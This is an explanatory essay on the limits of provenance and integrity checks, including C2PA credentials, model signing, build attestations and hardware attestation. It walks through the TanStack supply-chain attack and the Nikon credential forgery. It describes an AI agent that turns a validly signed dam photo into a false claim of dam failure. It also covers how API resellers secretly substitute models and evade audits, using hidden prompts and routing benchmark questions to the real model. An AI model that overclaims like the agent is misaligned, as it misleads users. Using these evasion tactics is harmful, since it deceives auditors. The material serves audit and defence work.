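# What AI provenance and integrity checks prove, and how to state what they do not

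## What a passed check shows and what people infer from it

Provenance and integrity checks are methods for finding out where a digital object came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Software developers apply them to AI models. Publishers and AI companies apply them to images, video, audio and text, and companies that run AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions for a user) apply them to records of the agents' actions. The usual tools are hashes, digital signatures, certificates, watermarks and audit logs. When a check passes and its assumptions hold, it supports one exact statement, called its guarantee. The person or program that acts on the result, called the relying party, often relies on a much broader statement than the guarantee.

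Suppose a newspaper, the Courier, publishes a photograph of water pouring over a dam. It attaches a Content Credential, a signed record of the file's history in a format maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. According to the record, a camera captured the image at the Arden dam on Tuesday morning and an editor then cropped it. A reader shares the file in a neighbourhood group with the comment that the dam has failed. Another member asks an AI agent what is happening. The agent runs the file through a validator, software that checks such records, and the result is "valid". The agent then writes that a verified photograph confirms the failure of the Arden dam. Every check passed and worked correctly, but the summary is false because the dam was releasing surplus water, as its engineers intended.

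### The mechanisms

A hash is a short value of fixed length that software computes from a file. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, says that with an approved hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. In practice, changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can therefore recompute the file's hash and compare the two. If they match, the file is the same, bit for bit. A mismatch shows that something differs but not how much, so the change may be one pixel or the whole picture. The copy of the original hash must be trustworthy because an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash beside it can make them match.

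Software computes a soft hash, or fingerprint, from how the content looks or sounds, so a resized or lightly edited copy still matches. Because matching allows for such changes, unrelated files sometimes match too. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft commissioned from its own experts, recommends that a person review each potential match.

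To create a digital signature, software usually hashes the data and then combines the hash with the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A passed check shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this data. NIST says that the security of the scheme depends on keeping the private key secret, and that following its standard does not ensure that a particular implementation is secure.

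A public key is only a long number. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that the key belongs to a named owner. To show why certificates are needed, NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The signature would still pass the mathematical check. NIST's standard therefore separates verifying a signature, which is mathematics, from validating it, which also requires assurance about who owns the key. Validators get part of that assurance from a trust list, which names the certificate issuers they accept.

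The same signing method can be used for many kinds of statement. In a Content Credential, the signed record is called the manifest, and the individual statements in it, such as "created" or "cropped", are called assertions. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone built a piece of software or what code a machine is running.

A watermark in AI-generated content is a pattern that an encoder places in the content itself and that people cannot easily see or hear. A detector with the right key uses statistics to look for the pattern. Young and colleagues explain that a watermark usually carries information about the content's origin, or at least an identifier that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. Engineers can make the mark fragile, so that mild changes invalidate it, or robust, so that it survives some of them. A screenshot drops a signature, which is stored alongside the content,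 but may keep a watermark, because the watermark is part of the content.

An audit log is a record of events, such as the requests a model received or the files an agent opened, that an operator keeps so that others can check later what happened. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If all the stored hashes match, and the latest hash matches a trustworthy copy held by the checker, the entries are the ones the software wrote. Hashes can't show whether the software recorded every event or described each one correctly.

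### From a passed check to a decision

Between the validator's "valid" and a family deciding to leave home lie five conclusions, and they rest on quite different support.

| Conclusion | For the photograph | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The data is unchanged | The image and its record match what the signer signed | Cryptography |
| This key signed it | Someone used the private key that pairs with this public key | Cryptography, if the key stayed secret |
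| The key belongs to the named party | The key is the Courier's | A signed certificate, and trust in the issuer's identity checks |
| The party's statement is true | A camera did capture this at the Arden dam on Tuesday morning | Trust in the Courier, its staff and its equipment |
| The content is safe, or fit for the purpose | The picture is good enough reason to evacuate | The relying party's own judgment, with other evidence |

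Even the conclusions in the cryptographic rows depend on the assumption that certain computations are too hard for an attacker, and NIST says that the algorithms in its 2023 standard are not expected to withstand a large quantum computer. If the assumption holds, though, these conclusions are far more certain than any lower in the table.

Watermark and soft-hash checks are statistical, unlike cryptographic signature checks. A watermark detector reports that a pattern is present more strongly than chance would explain, but it will flag some share of unmarked items, called the false positive rate. How much a positive result means also depends on how common marked items are. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 1% of images are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 images,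 it flags 90 of the 100 synthetic ones and 99 of the 9,900 others. Only about 48% of the flagged images are synthetic, even though the detector is right about 99% of real images. This detector looks for traces of synthesis rather than a planted mark, but the same formula applies to watermarks. If the false positive rate were 0.1% and the other figures stayed the same, about 90% of the flagged images would be synthetic.

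The remaining rows depend on trusting someone. C2PA (2025) states explicitly that its credentials do not assess whether the provenance data is true. A passed check means that the record is well-formed and untampered, that it goes with the file, and that the signer is associated with a known trust list. Jia and colleagues describe a path from the file to the signals a verifier can observe, then to an assessment of one specific claim, then to an action. They insist that every transition needs an explicit inference. A detector score may justify a closer look at an image but be far too weak to support a public accusation. The action depends on both the evidence and the consequences of being wrong, and validators have no information about those consequences.

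### "K says s"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) provides a precise notation for this gap, though it was designed for a different purpose, deciding when a computer should obey a request that reaches it through a chain of machines, programs and keys. A principal is anything that can make a statement, whether a person, a machine or an encryption key, and "A says s" records that principal A makes statement s. Whoever checks a signature made with key K on statement s may infer only "K says s".

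A second relation links principals. "A speaks for B" means that when A says something, others may believe that B says it too. A key speaks for its owner in this sense. Lampson and colleagues account for certificates with what they call the handoff rule: if A′ speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A.

None of this reaches s itself. The further rule comes from Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, who write "A controls s" as an abbreviation for "if A says s, then s". It expresses trust in A on the truth of s. On the photograph, let s be "a camera captured this image at the Arden dam on Tuesday morning" and let K be the key that signed the record. The full argument then runs:

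1. K says s. (The signature verifies.)
2. The issuer's key says that K speaks for the Courier. (This is the certificate, and its signature verifies.)
3. The issuer's key speaks for the Courier. (An assumption, which the validator's makers adopted when they put the issuer on the trust list.)
4. K speaks for the Courier. (By the handoff rule, from the certificate and the assumption about the issuer.)
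5. The Courier says s. (From the signature, now that K speaks for the Courier.)
6. The Courier controls s. (An assumption about the newspaper's reliability.)
7. Therefore s.

The conclusion depends heavily on the two assumptions. Trusting an issuer to identify the Courier's key lets the issuer speak for the Courier, as Lampson and colleagues observe, since the issuer could certify its own key under the newspaper's name. They also note that "A says s" means that others can proceed as though A had uttered s, not necessarily that A did. If a thief signs with the Courier's stolen key, the derivation still yields "the Courier says s", though nobody at the newspaper has seen the picture.

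A badge on a photograph leaves out the assumption that the Courier controls s. In the setting the logic came from, someone had written that assumption down in a file server's access control list, which records whose statements the server will act on for which requests. A reader looking at a photograph has no such list and relies instead on whatever general feeling the word "verified" produces.

Trust of this kind also applies to each statement separately. *Calculi for Access Control*, a set of lecture slides by Abadi, gives a small example: a principal asks for the deletion of two files, but the rules accept its word on only one of them, so only that deletion follows. Likewise, the Courier's readers might trust it about where its photographer stood but have no reason to trust it about whether a dam wall is sound.

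In the neighbourhood group, though, the Courier never said anything about the dam wall. Let t be "the dam has failed". The signature covers s, but t came from the reader who shared the file. A signed message remains just as valid when it arrives from an untrusted place, but the signature did not cover the reader's comment, which appeared next to the signed picture. The agent then treated the two as one. Lampson and colleagues have a notation for such reports, which they call quoting. "Agent quoting the Courier says t" means only that the agent says that the Courier says t, and the agent "could be mistaken or lying". To conclude that the Courier says t, a relying party must trust the agent as a reporter, and to conclude t it must also trust the Courier on dams. If the agent signed its summary with its own key, that would establish who made the mistake.

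The logic is a crude model of how people judge media. In it, trust is all or nothing, whereas readers trust by degrees. It also does not address time. Abadi and colleagues say that they do not explain how anyone comes to believe that a message is recent and not a replay. This omission matters for photographs, because an image from a flood two years ago, posted today as news, passes the same checks it passed when it was new. The logic is good at making every assumption explicit, so that someone can dispute it.

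### Provenance, authenticity and missing records

Provenance is the history of a file or action: who or what made it, when, and what changes followed. Authenticity is whether the content truthfully represents what it appears to show. The field's vocabulary blurs the two. C2PA has both words in its name, NIST refers to the "authenticity" of a signature, and Young and colleagues use "authentic" for media that a camera or microphone captured. But they warn that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on how far the consumer trusts the signer.

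A file's provenance record does not establish whether its content is truthful. A photographer can stage a scene, capture it with a secure camera and sign an accurate record of the capture. The picture then misleads even though its provenance is complete. A witness can film a real event on an old phone that attaches no record. An AI-generated diagram of the Arden dam, openly signed as AI-generated, may be a truthful guide to how the spillway works. A valid record can also be incomplete. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that someone may modify a file without updating its record, and that a later signer may then add a new credential.

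People also confuse a check that fails with a check that cannot be run. A check fails when a record is present but something in it does not hold, such as when the hash no longer matches the file. The failure shows a discrepancy, but not who caused it or whether anyone meant harm, since ordinary software can change a file and leave an outdated record attached. A signature may also be mathematically correct while its issuer is missing from the validator's trust list, which leaves the signer's identity unconfirmed but gives no reason to doubt the data.

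A check has nothing to test when there is no record. Social media platforms routinely remove or corrupt credentials when they resize and recompress images, according to C2PA, and most of the world's photographs never had any. In its explainer for the general public, C2PA answers "No" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. Jia and colleagues likewise conclude that missing credentials leave the origin unresolved, and that an absent watermark is inconclusive unless the content came from a service that marks its output. If the Courier's photograph had reached the group as a screenshot, the agent would have had no record to validate, but the picture would have been no less truthful.

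### The proposal to state limits

If the problem is unstated assumptions, an obvious remedy is to state them. A limit statement is a notice of what a passed, failed or missing check does not show. Beside the Courier's photograph it might read: "The Courier signed this image and its record, and neither has changed since. This does not show the dam's condition, or that claims others attach to the picture are true." The thesis is that provenance and integrity mechanisms should routinely come with such statements, for both people and software.

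Young and colleagues partly support this. They report general confusion about the purpose and limitations of these methods, and want testing that leads to open disclosure of weaknesses as well as strengths. But this is the judgment of a panel of specialists, who left in-depth studies of users to later work. They also favour a competing remedy, showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker signals for forensic investigators. That would not have helped in the Courier case, where the result was strong and the error came afterwards.

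We would need evidence to know whether a limit statement would have helped. The reader might have ignored it, or the agent might have dropped it from the summary for brevity. If the group had seen the statement, it might have made them doubt the Courier's accurate record of where and when the picture was taken, a harm to weigh against the false alarm.

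## Hashes and signatures on software and AI models

To fool somebody who compares hashes, an attacker needs a different file with the same hash. This is harder when the attacker must match a given file than when the attacker can choose both files. A hash function H has second-preimage resistance if, given a file x, nobody can feasibly find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x). It has collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but with a good function, finding one takes too long. If the hash has n bits, matching a given file takes about 2^n attempts, but finding any matching pair takes only about 2^(n/2), because k files form roughly k²/2 pairs and any of those pairs may match. For SHA-256, a common function with 256-bit hashes, the two attacks take about 2^256 and 2^128 attempts,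 and both are infeasible.

An outsider who wants to replace a publisher's good file with a bad one that has the same hash needs a second preimage. A dishonest publisher needs only a collision, because they can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, send the harmless one to reviewers and ship the other. The older hash function SHA-1 no longer protects against this. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has publicly found a second preimage for SHA-1.

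Even with a secure hash function, a match shows only that the file is identical to the one used to compute the published hash. If a website prints a model's hash beside the download link, an intruder who takes over the server can replace both the model and the hash, and users who check will still get a match. The check would still detect a damaged download, but to detect the replacement, users need a hash from another source, such as a copy saved before the intrusion or a signed statement from the developer.

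### Which model is the service running?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers distribute them as ordinary files. Two laboratories can use a published hash of those files to confirm that they tested the same model. They cannot use it to find out what data the developer trained on, or whether the model contains a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the developer planted the backdoor before computing the hash, every copy with the backdoor will match. A quantized version, in which a provider has rounded the weights to fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run, will not match even if its answers are almost the same.

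Someone who uses a model through an API, a remote service that takes requests and returns text, never receives the weights and so cannot check them against a hash. The provider can post the correct hash and run something else. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of such substitutions among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. The researchers found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in total, with a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

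Such a mismatch is evidence of substitution but not proof, as Zhang and colleagues stress. In a trial where they knew the true model, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model in the same family as the one advertised, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. A wish to save money does not explain those four. A matching fingerprint can also mislead. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, but for reasons the study could not establish, its accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions fell from 83.82% through Google's own API to about 37% through the resellers.

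Other obvious tests do worse. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They also asked models to identify themselves, which a provider can defeat with a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". Benchmark scores can mislead because a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. A provider can also substitute the cheaper model on only a fraction of requests, so that most answers an auditor sees come from the real one.

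Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test for such partial substitution. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, M, and so can check only models whose developers have released them. The auditor sends a batch of ordinary prompts to the service, then runs M over each reply and measures how surprising M finds each word (strictly, each token, a word or part of one). At position t, let s_t be the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability M gave to the token that actually appeared. Let H_t be the average surprisal M would expect there and σ_t² its variance. The score of a reply is

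z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

If M wrote the reply, z should roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so a value above 3 is rare. Another model tends to produce words to which M assigns low probability, which raises z.

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, usually without documenting them, which complicates the test. A higher temperature, for example, makes a model choose less likely words more often, so every reply looks more surprising. Mei and colleagues therefore score the whole batch at many temperatures and pick the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. They then count the replies that still have z above 3. To set a limit for this count, they run M themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, take the 95th percentile of the count in each, and use the largest. For short replies from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200, so the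 test flags a service at 8.

On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The substitution trials used constructed batches in which a cheaper model had written a random 10% of the replies. With 200 requests, the chance of detection for Qwen3.8-27B was as follows.

| Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
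| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

These are good results for a check that needs less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing. An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the 10% substitutions on short replies after Mei and colleagues adapted it and calibrated it to tolerate the same honest variation. But the newer test can miss the previous release, a substitute that a cheating provider might well choose. When that release came from the developer's platform and wrote long replies, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it had written a quarter of the replies. The test also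 flagged one service in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, apparently because the service adds its own instructions to each request, a practice its documentation discloses. A flag therefore means that too many replies were unusual for M under the settings the auditor allowed for, and the auditor still has to find out why.

### Signing a model

A signature lets a user check who vouches for a hash. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including weights and configuration files, collects the hashes in a list and signs the list. It can sign through Sigstore, a free public service that spares developers from guarding a long-lived private key. The signer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few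 minutes, and a public log records the signature.

Anyone with an account can sign a model this way, including somebody who downloaded it and altered it, so the user has to specify whose signature to expect. If that identity matches, the user learns that somebody in control of the developer's account signed exactly these files. This protects against a compromised download server, because the intruder can replace the model and its hash but can't sign with the developer's account. The user learns nothing new about the training data, and a developer who planted a backdoor can still sign the model. Old signatures also stay valid, so a version the developer has withdrawn as unsafe will still pass.

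### Build attestations

Most software reaches its users as a package, which an automated service builds from source code. A developer's signature on the package does not show that it came from the public source. Build attestations are meant to provide that evidence. Many projects on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service, to build and publish their packages. Each job follows a script called a workflow. While a release workflow runs, GitHub can issue it an OIDC token, a short-lived credential that identifies the project and the workflow. The registry accepts the token in place of a password, and Sigstore accepts it in place of a login. The resulting attestation is a signed statement that a package with a given hash came from a specific workflow in a specific source repository.

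SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that an impostor who uploads a package under a confusingly similar name cannot produce an attestation that links it to the real repository. npm's attestations meet SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, meaning that one build cannot influence another and build steps cannot reach the signing credentials. In May 2026 an attacker exploited this difference between the two levels.

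### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages, all with valid attestations. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the postmortem that Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the same day.

The day before, the attacker had copied a TanStack repository and added a disguised program of about 30,000 lines to the copy. On the morning of the 11th (all times are UTC), the attacker proposed a change to the real repository, titled "WIP: simplify history build". Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, and TanStack's main tests needed a maintainer's approval to run because the attacker was a new contributor. But a workflow that measured the size of the code used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which needs no approval and gives the job access to the real repository's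 resources. The workflow fetched the proposed code and built it, and building it ran the attacker's program.

The program put altered files into the cache, a store of downloaded components that later builds reuse to save time. The attacker had designed the program to save them under the exact name that TanStack's release workflow would look up. The measuring workflow gave that job read-only permissions because its author had seen the danger of running outsiders' code, but those permissions do not control writing to the cache. Two minutes after the files were in place, the attacker reduced the proposal to an empty change and closed it.

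Nothing more happened for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's code inside the release build. The code found the OIDC token in the build machine's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second accepted fix set off another round of uploads six minutes after the first.

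Anyone who installed an affected version ran a program that collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and other systems. The program then looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to infect those. According to SLSA, the worm reached more than 170 packages, some published by the AI company Mistral. It also hit the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, although outside investigators found no evidence of tampering in the code the company delivers to users. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages itself, because npm does not allow that when other packages depend on them.

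The attestations correctly listed the repository, workflow and build service that had produced the packages. They did not show that the packages contained what TanStack's developers had written, and users who inferred this on 11 May were wrong. Even a user who accepted only packages from the expected workflow would have accepted these.

Several reports said the malicious packages had valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project responds that GitHub's ordinary build machines meet only Level 2 and that a Level 3 service would have stopped the attack. The project is defending its own standard, but the sequence of events supports its claim, since the attacker relied on both a shared cache and a credential the build could access. The project also concedes that no rule about the resulting attestation can help once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow. A different kind of check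 could have helped, because both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running. Linsley considers this luck. An attacker who avoided breaking the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### Other compromised releases

In June 2026 GitHub closed much of the route the attacker had taken. GitHub (2026) announced that the new version of its standard tool for fetching code refuses common forms of the request that had fetched the attacker's code. A week later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) described a change that stops workflows from writing to the main cache if outsiders can trigger them.

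Neither change helps when the attacker already has a maintainer's access. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports a case from September involving an MCP server, a program that connects AI agents to outside tools. The attacker used the maintainer's account to edit the release workflow and commit malicious code, and GitHub then built and attested the package as usual. The attestation lists the attacker's commit. The security company CloudSEK said, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." Isolated builds would have made no difference, because the source itself was malicious. SLSA's newer Source Track addresses this weakness by recording how a change entered the source, including whether anybody reviewed it.

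The same case shows how hashes can help keep a malicious package in use. Developers usually keep a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of every package they use, so that later installations get identical files. A project that recorded the malicious version would have kept installing it, and the hash would have matched each time. CloudSEK advised treating any lockfile with that version as a warning sign in itself.

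Attackers have repeatedly obtained valid attestations. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) describes a hijacked build process at Red Hat that affected 32 packages in June, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August. Attestations still have some value, as an older incident shows.

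In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, in two rounds. They first altered the build cache, much as at TanStack, and the resulting packages had valid attestations. They then uploaded packages directly with an old password-like token that nobody had revoked, and those packages had no attestations. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that investigators could tell early on from the attestations that the first packages had come through the project's own workflow, so they could concentrate on the source code and the build. A user who insisted on attestations would have accepted the first round and rejected the second. Ultralytics' chief executive said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", but it had not. Socket reports that William Woodruff, whose company had helped to build the system, replied that the compromised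 packages had valid attestations and that the fault lay in how the project had secured its build process.

### Hardware attestation

Model signatures and build attestations apply to files. Neither can show a remote user what a provider is running at this moment. Hardware attestation is an attempt to do so with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. It works in four steps:

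1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The user sends a random number, and the chip signs the measurement together with that number, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expect.

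For a language model, the program also has to check the hash of the weights before it loads them. The chip has to sign the encryption key for the user's connection, because otherwise the provider could show the attestation of one machine and answer from another. Together, these steps let the user link a published weight hash to a running service. Cai and colleagues consider this approach a promising answer to model substitution, with much less slowdown than cryptographic proofs, but it needs suitable hardware and a provider willing to use it.

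Attestation also depends on the chip's keys staying secret. In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which they placed a small, cheap device between the processor and its memory. These systems encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value every time, so someone who can watch or replay the traffic can learn from it or interfere with it. In some of the attacks, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran in a protected area.

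Intel and AMD replied that attacks by someone with physical access to the machine are outside these products' threat model, meaning the products are not designed to stop them. This protection may be good enough for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears remote hackers. It is much less reassuring for a user who suspects the provider of substituting models, since the provider owns the machines and can open them. That user has to trust the provider's physical security or find an independent party to inspect it.

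### Proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the dependence on hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a mathematical proof that running the committed model on the user's input gives that output. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the proof system is sound and the user has the right commitment, the provider cannot pass off another model's output as the committed model's. The proof has to cover the random choices that a language model makes between likely words, or the provider could generate many answers and prove only the one it prefers. The main obstacle is the overhead, which is substantial for large language models according to Cai and colleagues.

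Both methods check which computation took place, but a correct computation can still give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition through OpenAI's own API, and it solved 14.44% of them. Even with valid proof that GPT-4o-mini produced every solution, about six in seven of those solutions would be wrong.

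## Signed photographs and video

A provider can prove what a model produced by rerunning it on the same input, but a photographed event can't be repeated. The evidence that a camera took the Courier's photograph at the Arden dam on Tuesday morning therefore has to come from the camera, at the moment of capture. Everyone who sees the picture later depends on what the camera recorded and on what other software has since done with that record.

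### From the camera to the validator

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, which defines the format, describes how a camera writes an image file and a set of assertions about it when the photographer presses the shutter. C2PA requires at least two assertions in every manifest. The actions assertion lists what the signer claims happened to the file, and the hard binding ties the manifest to the file with one or more hashes. A camera usually adds a thumbnail and details about itself. Google's Pixel 10 phone also labels every picture with a source type. According to IPTC, a standards body for news media, the phone labels ordinary photographs "computational capture" and marks pictures that its AI tools have changed as edited with generative AI.

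A signed record can include both the signer's own assertions and assertions that the software gathered from elsewhere when it wrote the record. A valid signature therefore doesn't show that the signer observed everything in the record.

A camera can hash a photograph as a whole. Video is harder, because people start watching before the whole file has arrived. For the MP4 family of formats, software can split the video into pieces and build a Merkle tree. It hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until a single hash remains. A player can then check one piece by recomputing the final hash from that piece and a few other hashes, ten if there are 1,024 pieces. Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, added rules for live streams, including streams with no known end time.

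The camera then lists its assertions in a structure called the claim and signs the claim with its private key. If someone changes an assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature check fails. C2PA's trust list covers issuers that certify hardware and software, so the signer a validator displays may be a camera or an editing program rather than a person.

A camera with an internet connection can also send a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, a service that signs the hash together with the current time. The timestamp shows that the signature existed by that time, but not when the photographer took the picture, since anyone can sign a ten-year-old picture today and get today's timestamp. A timestamp also lets a validator confirm, after the signing certificate has expired, that the camera signed the picture while the certificate was still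 valid.

When the Courier's editor crops the picture, the file changes and the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program checks the camera's manifest and stores it in a new manifest as an "ingredient", along with the result of the check. It then hashes the cropped file and signs the new manifest. Only the newest manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest, has a hash that a reader's validator can compare with the file. The reader can still verify the camera's signature on the older manifest, but unless they have the original file, they have to trust the editing program to have linked that manifest to the right picture. If an editor repainted the sky and the program listed only a crop, the new manifest would still pass validation.

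A validator compares the file with the hash in the active manifest, checks the assertions and the signature, traces the certificate to an issuer on the trust list, and displays the result. C2PA says the result concerns the record's integrity and its link to the file, not whether the record is true. But the specification defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that someone can cryptographically verify as untampered. Most people would call that integrity, and a newspaper reader who sees "authentic" is unlikely to have C2PA's definition in mind.

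### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software for its Z6 III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, which signs photographs with Content Credentials. Nikon (2025) says the service "increases the credibility of images". About a week after the release, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes the experiment. Horshack had two Z6 III cameras and had turned on credentials in only one. With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the credentialed camera. There he used the multiple exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an existing file. He left the lens cap on, so the new shot was black and the whole visible image came from the other camera. The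 credentialed camera signed the result, and the public validator of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, accepted it. In the following weeks he got the camera to sign an exact digital copy, rather than a photograph of a screen, of an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

Horshack did not break the cryptography. Nobody had altered the file since the camera signed it with its own key, and the certificate correctly identified a Nikon camera. The error was to infer that the camera had captured the picture because it had signed a claim that it did. To make that inference, the relying party had to assume that the camera's claims about what it captured were true or, in Lampson and Abadi's notation, that the camera "controls" those claims. Nikon's software made that assumption false from the first day of the service.

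PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced a suspension the next day. Later that month, Nikon told registered users that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance" and that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had used the camera honestly.

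The suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera with a certificate could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which a forger had no reason to do. Revocation is supposed to make such signatures fail validation. The issuer announces that a certificate is no longer valid, and validators that look it up reject its signatures. The common C2PA validation tools could run this check but did not do so by default. When Horshack made them run it, they rejected his forgeries.

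*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still displayed the signature on one of his AI images as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, displayed it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. By this point a second assumption had also failed, that the key still identified a Nikon camera. Nikon no longer vouched for this, but some validators still relied on it.

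Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could to deal with the flaw. That seems fair for the weeks after he reported it. But before launch, Nikon could have set the camera to refuse to sign multiple exposures, a remedy both he and PetaPixel suggested.

Someone can also fake a scene by pointing a camera at a screen, even if the camera's software works perfectly. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check meant to distinguish a three-dimensional subject from an image on a display. As of December 2026, the service covers still pictures only. Depth is useful evidence that a signature alone can't supply, but a flat result doesn't necessarily mean cheating, because people also photograph paintings and documents. Detecting depth doesn't rule out deception either, since a staged scene also has depth.

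### Testing the standard

The finding about Adobe's validator comes from what Golaszewski and colleagues describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and C2PA's product certification programme, and later considered versions 2.3 and 2.4. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, an image forensics specialist, has been evaluating C2PA since it appeared in 2021.

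By their reading, the specifications make only two security claims:

1. **Claim integrity.** Conforming validators can detect tampering with the credentials.
2. **Weak file integrity.** Conforming validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.

They argue that any such system also needs three more properties:

3. **Timestamp agreement.** The device that wrote the record and the validator agree on the timestamp.
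4. **Validator consistency.** Conforming validators that use the same version and the same trust lists reach the same result.
5. **Strong file integrity.** Conforming validators can detect a change to any bit of the file.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. Part of the evidence is a formal analysis with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol. The analyst describes each participant, such as the camera, the timestamp authority and the validator, as a sequence of messages it sends and receives. In the analysis, an attacker can read, block and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. The program starts from the point where one participant has finished, such as when a validator has accepted a record, and works out every essentially different sequence of events that could have led there. The camera and the validator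 agree if they hold the same values in all of those sequences, and any sequence where their values differ is an attack.

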